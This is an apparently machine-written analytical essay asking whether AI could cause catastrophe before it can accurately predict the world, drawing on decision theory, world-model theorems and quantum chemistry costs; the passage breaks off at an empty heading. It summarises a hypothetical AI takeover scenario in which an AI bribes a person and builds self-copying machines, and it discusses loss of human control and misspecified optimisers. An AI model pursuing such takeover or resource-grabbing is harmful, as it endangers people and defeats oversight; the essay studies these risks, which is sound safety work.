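# Whether AI could cause catastrophe long before it can accurately predict the world

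## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The ordering claim is that destructive capability, the ability to cause harm on the scale of a catastrophe, arrives long before anyone or anything can predict the world accurately enough to plan carefully. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI from causing serious harm, and much of it concerns superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Destructive capability and accurate prediction need not arrive together, though people who picture a superintelligence tend to assume it can both do enormous damage and work out in advance what any action will lead to.

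If that is right, there will be a period in which AI systems, or people using them, can cause a catastrophe but nobody can predict the effects of large actions well enough to guide decisions. Good intentions would offer limited protection, because an AI might care about exactly the right things and still have no reliable way to tell which of its plans would serve them.

The claim has no single author and draws on computational science, control theory, decision theory and AI safety. Some of the evidence for it first appeared in arguments for nearly the opposite conclusion, that it would be hard for an AI to take over the world.

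### Where the question came from

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could foresee everything because it knew all the forces of nature and the situation of every object. For this intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain". In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) cite Laplace's idea as one reason people assume that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power.

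The modern version that provoked most of the argument is a scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the scenario, an AI gets access to the internet, orders custom proteins by email and bribes or persuades someone to mix them in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds tiny self-copying machines. These spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bodies and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound" model because he thinks a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do at least this well, and might do something better that no human has thought of.

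The scenario depends on prediction because it includes no failed batches or test releases, so the AI must already know whatever a human laboratory would learn by trial and error. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that this would take too much computation. He remarks that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding (working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) without planet-sized supercomputers, and that one hears this less since AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts protein shapes. This is a fair reply about protein folding, since AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures instead of running the simulation the critics had in mind. It doesn't settle whether other problems have equally good shortcuts.

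Two replies followed in 2023. A computational physicist who writes as titotal looked at how much computation it takes to calculate one property of a crystal, and argued that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan almost certainly requires more than is practical. titotal concluded that the AI would have to run slow experiments, which people might notice. Heninger and Johnson argued that chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in a forecast, makes some predictions impossible at any level of intelligence. They found this hopeful, because if even a superintelligence cannot predict how a person will respond, it will find it harder to control that person precisely over the long term.

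Both replies used the difficulty of prediction as a reason to doubt that an AI could take over. In the ordering claim, the same difficulty is a reason for concern. As prediction gets harder, a plan for killing everyone that depends on near-perfect prediction becomes less plausible, but so does a plan for running the world well. If cruder methods are enough to cause catastrophe, the difficulty of prediction hinders a careful planner more than a destructive one.

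*A stubborn unbeliever finally gets the depth of the AI alignment problem* is an essay by someone who deploys AI in industry and had long struggled to feel worried about it. The reason was computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to go through every step. To build nanobots or a new virus, an AI would therefore need physical experiments, which are slow and messy. The author never withdrew that point, but found it less reassuring after noticing that petroleum, tobacco and social media companies already do large-scale damage by pursuing goals that diverge from the public's, with no new physics and no master plan.

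### The four premises

The ordering claim rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion. All four are labeled premises here because later steps also build on the conclusion.

1. Careful planning by consequences needs a faithful world model, that is, an accurate way to predict what each plan would do.
2. Such a model will be very expensive, or impossible, for a long time.
3. Catastrophic harm needs far less prediction.
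4. So there is a period in which the ability to cause catastrophic harm exists and the ability to plan carefully by consequences does not.

The argument could fail in several ways. Careful action may not need much foresight, because a cautious agent can take small reversible steps, watch what happens and correct course. Learned shortcuts like AlphaFold 2 may make good prediction possible with little computation in every domain. Or large-scale harm may itself require such precise engineering that only an excellent predictor could cause it, in which case the two abilities would arrive together. If they arrived three weeks apart, the fourth line would be true but of little interest. The ordering claim needs a gap long enough for somebody to use the destructive ability, deliberately or by accident.

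The claim depends largely on how much predictive ability an AI needs to cause harm, and the literature disagrees about this. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, includes an argument that doesn't assume superhuman foresight. It says that AI systems with "merely human-level" ability could quickly come to rival human civilization in population and resources. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. We would take those people seriously as a threat even if they couldn't simulate the Earth.

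On the other side, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the danger comes from competence. They study an AI with a fixed consequentialist objective, meaning a goal that is defined by outcomes and never revised. Because human preferences are too complex to write down, the objective will be somewhat wrong. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing it leads to catastrophe once the AI is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour under the same conditions is safe. Constraining the AI's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still yields useful results.

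The result covers only one route to catastrophe, in which an AI optimises the wrong goal too well, and leaves out people using AI as a weapon. It would cast doubt on the third premise if every catastrophe happened this way. Even on this route, an AI can be extremely good at predicting whatever raises its score and very bad at predicting the things its objective omits, which is where the damage occurs. So the proof counts against the idea that blundering alone is dangerous in such environments, but it doesn't show that a dangerous system must predict everything people care about.

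Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related claim about the challenges that a sudden acceleration of technology would bring. Superintelligence with the right goals could solve some of them, but others will arrive before it does. Forethought worries mostly that institutions will not have enough time for deliberation and slow trial and error. The ordering claim adds a technical reason to expect help to come late, because even a well-meaning AI may lack the foresight needed to meet these challenges.

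### World models and planning by values

A world model is anything that takes a state of the world and an action and predicts what would probably happen next. This definition is deliberately loose, and includes a physics simulation, a neural network trained on records of past events, and an experienced engineer's hunch about a bridge.

Value-guided planning means choosing among plans by predicting their consequences and scoring those consequences by a set of values. Because the scores depend on the predictions, a wrong prediction can lead a planner to approve a plan that conflicts with its values. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a new pesticide will not harm bees, a planner that values bees will approve the pesticide.

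A faithful world model is accurate enough about everything the planner's values depend on to rank plans correctly, including plans nobody has tried. This standard is lower than Laplace's. A planner who cares about flood deaths doesn't need to know where each raindrop lands, and even a rough model will rank two plans correctly when one is far better. The standard is still demanding, because past data give the least guidance about untried plans and because ordinary human values depend on many things, such as health, freedom and the state of the oceans. An error about any of them can make the ranking wrong. An agent indifferent to most of these things has far fewer to model accurately.

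Predicting the world is a different problem from predicting what an AI will do, and either could turn out to be solvable without the other. Yampolskiy addresses the second problem in *Building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette*. He argues that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions, and that the control problem has no solution for AIs that can improve themselves. The ordering claim is about an AI's forecasts of everything else, such as what a molecule, a cell, a market or a government will do after somebody acts.

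### Four levels of harm

It helps to separate four levels of catastrophe, because they differ greatly in what it takes to cause them. Mass casualties means a very large number of deaths while the surrounding society keeps functioning. Societal collapse means a lasting, widespread breakdown of the systems that feed, power and govern a population. Loss of human control means people can no longer correct AI systems, stop them or take decisions back from them. Extinction means no one survives.

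These levels don't follow a strict order. People could lose control without anyone dying that day, and a war could kill millions while humans remained in control. Each level may also require a different amount of prediction. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people without anyone planning it. Deliberately causing extinction seems far harder, because a plan would have to reach everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines. But extinction might also follow slowly from loss of control, without any plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), which analyzes how AI might end civilization, also treats extinction as requiring separate analysis.

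The requirement for loss of control is hard to pin down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden version in which a single AI competently takes actions that end in catastrophe. The AI needs only enough competence to make and carry out plans that lead there, whether or not it intends the result. The worked example, however, is a work of fiction in which a superintelligence creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the paper acknowledges that some readers may find the pathway unrealistic. It adds that discussions of this risk tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios. This makes the ordering claim hard to test, because nobody can count the predictions a plan needs until its steps are written down.

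The levels also clarify part of the 2023 dispute. Yudkowsky sets the lowest possible standard for success: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", where alignment means getting an AI to pursue the right goals. The scenario that titotal attacked was therefore a plan to kill everyone on Earth. Showing that such a plan is beyond computation would be reassuring about one route to extinction, but would barely address the risk of mass casualties.

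### Measuring the cost of prediction

The second premise is about how much computation is needed, which is measured in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does each second.

For many simulations the cost grows as a power of the size of the system:

cost ≈ c × N^p

Here N is the size of the system, such as the number of electrons or atoms, c is a constant that depends on the method, and p is the scaling exponent. Doubling the size of the system multiplies the computation required by 8 (2 × 2 × 2) when p is 3, and by 128 when p is 7.

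By the same formula, a thousand times more computing lets a method with exponent 3 handle a system ten times larger, but a method with exponent 7 can handle one only about 2.7 times larger. This is why faster computers help some methods much more than others, and why the exponent often matters more than the speed of the machine. Some exact methods scale worse than any power, because each added particle multiplies the computing required by a fixed factor.

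We can judge whether a computation is feasible by comparing it with a frontier training run, the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. A round figure for such a run is 10^26 FLOP. It comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A cluster of chips sustaining 10^19 FLOP/s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days.

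The word "most" leaves room for bigger runs. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, and guesses that its next big run will take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That makes little difference here, because at exponent 7, fifteen times the computing is enough for a system less than one and a half times as large.

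Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that simulating 100 particles takes 10^15 FLOP. If the compute needed grows as the cube of the number of particles, 10^26 FLOP is enough to simulate about 460,000 particles. If it grows as the seventh power, the same compute is enough for about 3,700. If each added particle doubles the compute needed, it is enough for 136.

Even these figures slightly overstate how much simulation is possible. AI training can use low-precision numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while physical simulation often needs 64, so hardware that performs 10^26 operations in training would perform fewer in a physics simulation. The figures also cover only a single rollout, which is one simulated run of a plan from start to finish. A planner who compares a thousand plans, and runs each a thousand times because chance affects the outcome, needs a million rollouts, so a total of 10^26 FLOP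 allows 10^20 for each.

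## What planning by consequences requires of a world model

The ordering claim's first premise is that careful planning by consequences needs a faithful world model. To see how accurate the model must be, it helps to go through what a planner does with it:

1. Propose K plans.
2. Run M rollouts of each plan in the world model.
3. Score every outcome by the values, and average the scores for each plan.
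4. Carry out the plan with the highest average.

If one rollout costs C, then

total cost = K × M × C

The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many rollouts. Estimating the risk of rare disasters takes even more. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. A planner that simulates it a thousand times has a 99.9% chance of seeing no disaster. To be 95% confident that a plan's risk is below one in a million, the planner would need about three million runs without a disaster. Statisticians can steer simulations toward rare outcomes, but only if they have some idea of how the disaster would happen.

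The formula also assumes that each plan is fixed from the start. Most real plans include later choices, such as what to do if a vaccine fails, so the planner has to find the best later choice within every rollout. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls a paper he co-wrote on such decision trees. Choosing the best option and averaging over chance are each simple alone, but when a tree mixes them, "no simplification is possible" and the planner must work through it level by level. With ten options and a hundred random outcomes at each of three decision points, the tree has a billion branches. Game-playing programs skip most branches, which works if they are good at predicting which ones matter.

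### How errors build up

Extra rollouts reduce only the error that comes from chance. If the model is wrong, a million runs will give a precise estimate of the wrong value.

A standard measure of how wrong it is at each step is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event. If the model gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance and the true chance is 32%, the distance for "rain or no rain" is 0.02. Suppose the distance is at most e at every step, whatever the current state and action. Then after H steps

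error in the probability of any outcome ≤ H × e

We can see why by replacing the world's steps with the model's, one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of a given outcome by at most e, and after H replacements the whole sequence comes from the model.

Ten years of daily planning takes about 3,650 steps. To be sure that the final probabilities are right to within one percentage point, the planner needs a daily error e of no more than about 2.7 in a million. With a daily error of one in a thousand, the guarantee no longer puts any limit on the error in the final probabilities after 1,000 days.

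This is a worst case, in which every day's error pushes in the same direction and none fade. Errors often partly cancel, and in some systems they fade. A room with a thermostat ends up at the same temperature however badly a model predicted the morning. In chaotic systems, though, small errors grow. A planner may also not need one-point accuracy. If scores run from 0 to 1, the model's estimate of each plan's average score is off by at most H × e, so it can put two plans in the wrong order only if their true average scores are within 2 × H × e of each other.

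More importantly, a planner can observe the true state every 30 days and plan again from there, which resets the error to zero each time. To stay accurate to within one point between observations, it then needs an e of only about 3.3 in 10,000, roughly 120 times the error it could allow without observing. This supports the objection that a cautious agent can correct course as it goes, but only where the agent can undo a mistake once it notices. Monthly checks work well for a budget, but they do little good after someone releases a self-spreading organism. The planner also still has to estimate where this month's step leads, just as a chess player who replans every move still has to judge whether a position is promising.

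### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even if each plan's estimate is right on average, the plan with the highest estimate will tend to be worse than it looks, because it probably ranked first partly on merit and partly through errors in its favor. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example in which all the plans are equally good and the estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve. With three plans, the highest estimate exceeds that plan's true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the prediction error. With ten plans, the figure is 1.54. The same calculation gives about 3.2 for a thousand plans and 4.9 for a million, so searching more plans raises the highest estimate without finding a better plan.

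If the plans really are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the planner chooses. The danger comes from comparing the plan with the highest estimate to doing nothing. Given a thousand useless plans and an accurate estimate for doing nothing, the planner will find a plan that seems 3.2 standard deviations better and carry it out.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when plans differ a lot in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some figures because of a simulation error, but this finding still held. Errors shared across plans also weaken the curse, because a model that is equally wrong about next year's harvest under every plan can still rank the plans correctly.

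Choosing the option with the highest estimated value works even less well when some estimates have larger errors than others. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half were "speculative", meaning the errors in their estimates were four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

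Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back toward a prior guess, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. If the prior guess is zero, this means multiplying the estimate by

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the correction factor was 0.8 for the well-evidenced charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, and the highest corrected estimate was the best guide. But titotal could calculate these factors only because titotal knew the simulation's true values and errors. A planner considering an untried plan has to guess how wrong its model is likely to be, and a wide search will turn up many such plans.

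### What happens to things the model leaves out

If a planner values wetlands but its model makes no predictions about them, every plan gets the same score for wetlands, so they don't affect its choice. The planner will choose a plan that drains them all if that plan raises farm income by one dollar. Searching harder makes this more likely, because plans that drain the wetlands have more land to use for everything the model does track.

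In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a related result about objectives that omit some of what people value. When everything people value draws on shared resources, a strong enough optimiser takes resources away from whatever the objective omits, and under certain conditions this leaves people worse off than if the optimiser had done nothing. Their theorem is about gaps in the objective, but a gap in the planner's world model has the same effect on its choice.

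These gaps could be large. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) observes that people usually think of world models as models of the physical world. He argues that a world model meant to veto an AI's harmful actions must also cover people's social and mental lives, because unforeseen consequences are at least as common there as in the physical world.

No model can include everything, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a useful one doesn't have to. The dispute is over how much an agent can leave out of its model and still be competent.

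### Must a competent agent have a world model?

An early argument that a system that plans by consequences must have a world model comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes under control, such as an airport's control tower. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the outcomes had the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this always responds to the same state of the system with the same action, and they called such a regulator a model of the system.

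Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, published as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, proves much less than its title promises. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that a regulator could qualify as a model by taking the same action in every state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. The theorem also has a strange measure of success, the predictability of outcomes, by which an airport where every plane crashed would score perfectly. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that applies to all good regulators, but their "model" consists of beliefs that an observer can attribute to the regulator, and these can be trivial.

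Wentworth also found conditions under which a regulator must build a model. The regulator receives some information early, must store as little of it as possible, and only later learns which of many problems it has to solve. Because it can't tell in advance which facts will matter, the smallest memory that always allows the best decision is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system. A regulator given a single task from the start could store much less.

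Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent makes good decisions even after many different changes to its environment, those decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the agent's score. When the decisions fall only slightly short of the best possible, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. However, the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image, so it has little bearing on plans that change the world.

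The 2025 theorem does cover agents that act on their environment. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the whole state, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent pursues goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between sequences. On each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then reveal an estimate P̂ of that probability, with

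|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent must try an action many times and can aim either for at most k successes or for more than k. A competent agent aims for whichever is more likely, so the value of k at which it switches goals shows roughly how often the action succeeds.

The guarantee is fairly loose. If an agent achieves goals of depth 100 at 90% of the best possible success rate, its estimate of a 50% probability can still be off by up to about 7.5 percentage points, more than 20,000 times the daily error that ten-year planning allowed in the worst case. For a one-in-a-million event, the permitted error is about 150 times the probability. So an agent can meet this standard of competence without learning much about rare disasters. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't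 apply to a world in which extinction is possible. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

Some of the assumptions are unnecessary. In a small simulated world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't randomise. But in the extension to partial observation, the goals still refer to the true state of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

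These theorems support the first premise for agents that must handle many goals over long horizons. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. If causing a catastrophe took that kind of general competence, this would weaken the claim that AI could cause one long before it can accurately predict the world. But the theorems don't show that an agent good at only a few things needs an accurate model, and even a very general agent might have a model too crude for careful planning.

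### Modelling only what affects the score

MuZero, a program DeepMind described in 2020, shows how much a planner with a single goal can leave out of its world model. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules, and it planned by looking ahead in a model it had learned. That model only had to predict the rewards, the eventual score and which moves were promising, and didn't have to reproduce the board or the screen.

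Christopher Grimm and colleagues named the general principle value equivalence in the same year. Two models are value equivalent if they yield the same expected scores at each step for a given set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and scoring functions. A planner that needs only those scores can use either model, even if one is wrong about most of the world.

A world model can leave out less detail when the values it serves cover nearly everything. Grimm and colleagues proved that as one adds policies and scoring functions, fewer models give the same expected scores as the true model, until only the true one is left. In a world with a million states, a full model needs 999,999 independent probabilities for each state and action. Matching one expected score puts one constraint on those probabilities, so matching 999,999 independent scores would fix them completely.

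A planner with broad values could still use a single scoring function, combining health, freedom and the state of the oceans into one number and trying to predict that number directly. In principle, this would keep much of the saving. But such a model would be hard to learn, because MuZero could play millions of games and see the result of each, whereas nobody has millions of finished histories of the world with correct scores attached. The planner could also treat few situations as identical, since most large differences between them would matter to somebody.

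A planner with a narrow goal can model less of the world than one with a broad goal, and it can learn from quicker feedback. It still has to predict whatever influences its score. A program that maximises a company's revenue has to anticipate customers and competitors, but it can ignore the company's pollution of a river until a lawsuit threatens that revenue.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers have asked whether anyone can foresee enough to choose acts by their consequences. In 2000 James Lenman raised the problem as an objection to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. Small acts can change who will exist. Delaying a stranger for a minute may change when they conceive a child, and therefore which child they have. That child's actions will affect others for centuries. Lenman argued that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total,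 so they give us very little reason to think that one act has better consequences overall than another.

The main reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Delaying the stranger is as likely to prevent the birth of a future tyrant as to cause it, so a planner that ranks plans by their average score can ignore both possibilities. Hilary Greaves defended this reply in 2016 for cases where we have no reason to expect the hidden effects to be better under one plan than another. If she is right, a faithful world model can fail to predict almost everything that will happen, as long as it gets the expected differences between plans right.

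Greaves thinks the reply fails when we have reasons to expect large indirect effects but the reasons conflict and we don't know how to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. For example, handing out bed nets against malaria saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of the population, which could be good or bad for the people who live later. The planner would need to know how child survival affects birth rates and what those changes do to a country over several generations. More rollouts would not settle these questions, and the answers could reverse the planner's ranking.

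## Quantum chemistry: what it costs to predict matter from first principles

The second premise of the ordering claim is that a faithful world model will require a very large amount of computing, or be impossible, for a long time. Chemistry is a good test of this because chemists already know the basic equation. A first-principles simulation solves that equation without fitting anything to the case at hand, so the main obstacle to a correct prediction is the amount of computing.

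For a molecule or crystal in a steady state, the equation is the Schrödinger equation in the form

H Ψ = E Ψ

Ψ, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. H adds up the electrons' energy of motion, their attraction to the atomic nuclei, and the repulsion between every pair of electrons. The lowest E that solves the equation is the ground-state energy. Chemists usually solve the equation with the nuclei held still, because nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move much more slowly. Repeating the calculation with the nuclei in different positions gives an energy landscape. Its valleys are stable molecules, and the height of the passes between them determines how fast one molecule turns into another.

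Chemists usually aim for an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call chemical accuracy. Reaction rates depend exponentially on the height of the energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 5 kcal/mol changes it more than 4,000-fold. With the larger error, a planner could expect a drug to last a week in the body when it lasts about two minutes.

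### Why nobody solves the equation exactly

Because every electron repels every other, a solver can't treat them one at a time. Suppose we divide space into a grid with K points along each of its three dimensions. One electron then has K^3 possible positions, and N electrons have

K^(3N)

possible arrangements, each with its own number in the wavefunction. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only 10 grid points per dimension, their wavefunction has 10^84 entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are identical, so a clever program could store each arrangement once instead of once for every way of labeling the electrons. That would still leave more than 10^54 entries.

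The salt example comes from titotal's 2023 post, which also mistakenly gives titanium dioxide 1,000 electrons per unit cell, the small block that repeats to form the crystal. The unit cell of rutile, the most common form, has two titanium atoms with 22 electrons each and four oxygen atoms with 8 each, for a total of 76. On the same grid, the wavefunction would need 10^228 entries, not 10^3,000. An exact solution is infeasible with either number, but the correction matters a good deal for approximate methods.

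### The ladder of methods

Density functional theory (DFT) avoids the wavefunction by working with the electron density, which depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. In principle the density determines the ground-state energy exactly, but nobody knows a usable exact formula for one part of that energy, so chemists approximate it, sometimes with a neural network trained on more accurate calculations. Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, puts DFT's errors at a few kcal/mol on standard tests of small molecules. That accuracy is often enough to predict which products a reaction will yield.

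The GW method, named after two symbols in its central formula, calculates how much a material's energy changes when it gains or loses an electron, accounting for how the other electrons shift in response. Physicists use it to predict band gaps, the ranges of energy that no electron in a material can have. The band gap determines the color of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs.

Coupled cluster methods start from a mean-field calculation, in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others. They then add corrections for electrons jumping together into empty orbitals (states an electron can occupy). The popular version, CCSD(T), includes jumps by one and two electrons in full and estimates the effect of jumps by three.

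Full configuration interaction (FCI) includes every way of placing the electrons in the orbitals. Chemists call each arrangement a determinant. Its result is exact for the orbitals chosen, though any finite set of orbitals is an approximation.

| Method | What it approximates | Typical accuracy | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | One term in the energy | A few kcal/mol for small molecules; the simplest version often halves a band gap | About N^3 |
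| GW | The response of the other electrons | Band gaps mostly within about 10% | About N^4 |
| CCSD(T) | Joint jumps by three or more electrons | About 1 kcal/mol if the mean-field start is good | N^7 |
| FCI | Nothing beyond the choice of orbitals | Exact for those orbitals | Exponential |

titotal worked out what the first two rows mean in practice. Suppose a 128-core computer takes one minute for a simple DFT calculation on 100 electrons, and suppose the two methods differ only in how their cost grows.

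| Electrons | DFT (N^3) | GW (N^4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | Over 16 hours | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even GW, the computationally intensive method, is not very accurate. In the 2006 comparison that titotal used, a thorough form of GW missed the band gap of diamond by 8%, calcium oxide by 7% and zinc oxide by 11%. titotal asked how long it would take to get within 1% for any material, and concluded that no practical method could guarantee this in any amount of time.

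By the same arithmetic, though, DFT would take under half a minute for the 76 electrons of titanium dioxide, and GW about 33 minutes. A perfect crystal takes little computing time because one small block repeats, so the difficulty with crystals is accuracy. Computing time becomes a problem when nothing repeats, as with an impurity in a chip or a protein in water.

More hardware allows larger calculations, but only up to a point. If each of titotal's cores performs 4 × 10^10 operations a second, then 10^26 FLOP, the round figure for a frontier training run, would be enough to run DFT on about 690,000 electrons or GW on about 24,000. A single protein of several hundred amino acids has roughly 24,000 electrons, not counting the water around it. The GW calculation would give one property of that protein, with its atoms fixed in a single arrangement.

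Rough methods are still useful for choosing among candidates. titotal describes searches in which a fast simulation discards 90% of the possible materials, a slower one narrows down the rest, and a laboratory makes the few that remain. Some materials will get through the simulations because errors made them look better than they are, as the optimizer's curse predicts, and the laboratory work rules those out. A planner that has to succeed without experiments can't make that final check.

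### The largest exact calculation

*Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest FCI calculation so far, on a single magnesium atom. Placing the atom's 12 electrons in 100 orbitals gives 1.05 × 10^15 determinants. The calculation ran for 8.6 hours on 1,500 supercomputer nodes, and the team compressed the stored wavefunctions from 112 petabytes to 457 terabytes. The computed energy was within about 0.005 kcal/mol of the exact value for those orbitals.

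This was a large advance, because the previous 35 years had raised the record only from billions of determinants to trillions. But the same calculation for two magnesium atoms would put 24 electrons in 200 orbitals, giving about 6 × 10^30 determinants, far too many even for a computer a million times larger.

But nearly all of those determinants contribute almost nothing. The previous record, an exact calculation on propane with a minimal set of orbitals, took 256 nodes nearly five days to handle 1.3 trillion determinants. Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024), in *Go Green*, repeated it with a program that adds only the determinants that matter to the energy. They matched the exact answer to about a thousandth of a kcal/mol in about six hours on one node, using 16 million determinants, roughly one in 80,000 of those in the exact calculation. CCSD(T) took a few seconds and was off by 0.26 kcal/mol.

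The exponential growth in computation therefore comes from treating every arrangement as if it might matter. For an ordinary molecule like propane, chemists can get nearly the same answer with very little computation. It is harder to say whether they can do the same for molecules in which many arrangements matter.

### The FeMo-cofactor

Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia with the enzyme nitrogenase. The reaction takes place at the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulfur atoms and a carbon atom. For years this cluster was the standard example of a problem for quantum computers, which can represent a wavefunction directly in their own quantum states. Researchers compared quantum algorithms on a model of the cluster with 113 electrons and 76 orbitals, each with room for two electrons. FCI on this model would involve more than 10^35 determinants.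 A leading approximate calculation had an estimated error of about 63 kcal/mol.

In January 2026 Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, solved the model on conventional computers to about 1 kcal/mol. They had noticed that the cluster has a great many states with similar energies, but that each state is fairly simple. Each iron atom acts like a small magnet that points up or down, and 35 patterns of ups and downs fit the cluster's overall magnetism. Within each pattern some electrons can sit in several places, which brings the number of candidates to 78,750. Zhai and colleagues narrowed these down in stages:

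1. They ran a cheap mean-field calculation from all 78,750 starting points and kept 24 results for each magnetic pattern, or 840 in total.
2. They applied coupled cluster with one- and two-electron jumps to the 840, and kept 12 to 24 for each pattern.
3. They added three-electron jumps and ranked the survivors again.
4. For the few best candidates they added four-electron jumps. They also ran a separate method, the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which stores the wavefunction as a chain of matrices and becomes exact as the matrices grow.

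Neither method reached the target directly, so the team extrapolated from a series of increasingly accurate calculations. The two extrapolated energies differ by about 0.6 kcal/mol. This agreement is good evidence because the methods have different weaknesses. Coupled cluster works poorly from a bad starting state, and DMRG when the electrons are heavily entangled. Zhai and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.31 kcal/mol, or 1.25 on a more cautious reading, since no theory guarantees the extrapolation. Without extrapolation, the largest DMRG calculation was still almost 9 kcal/mol above the final estimate.

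The DMRG calculations took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. Zhai and colleagues estimate the arithmetic at roughly 5 × 10^19 FLOP, about one two-millionth of 10^26. They estimate that reaching an accuracy of 1 kcal/mol with DMRG alone, without extrapolation, would take about 23 hours on the Frontier supercomputer at perfect efficiency. A recent estimate for a future quantum computer is 8.6 hours.

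We should therefore be wary of calling a calculation infeasible just because current methods scale badly. The decisive step was an idea about what the quantum states look like, and AI systems may find more such ideas.

But the solved problem is much smaller than the chemical one. The model freezes the atoms, replaces most of the surrounding protein with a smooth background, and leaves out many orbitals. When Zhai and colleagues ran rougher calculations with up to 404 orbitals, or with the average electrical effect of a moving protein, much of the pattern of low-energy states stayed the same. However, the rougher method can put states in the wrong order when their energies are within about 5 kcal/mol. Even in the small model, at least two magnetic patterns tie for the lowest energy. The calculation also covers only the cluster at rest, before it acts on nitrogen, and Zhai and colleagues call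 the ground-state energy "only the starting point" for understanding how the enzyme works.

### How hard is chemistry in general?

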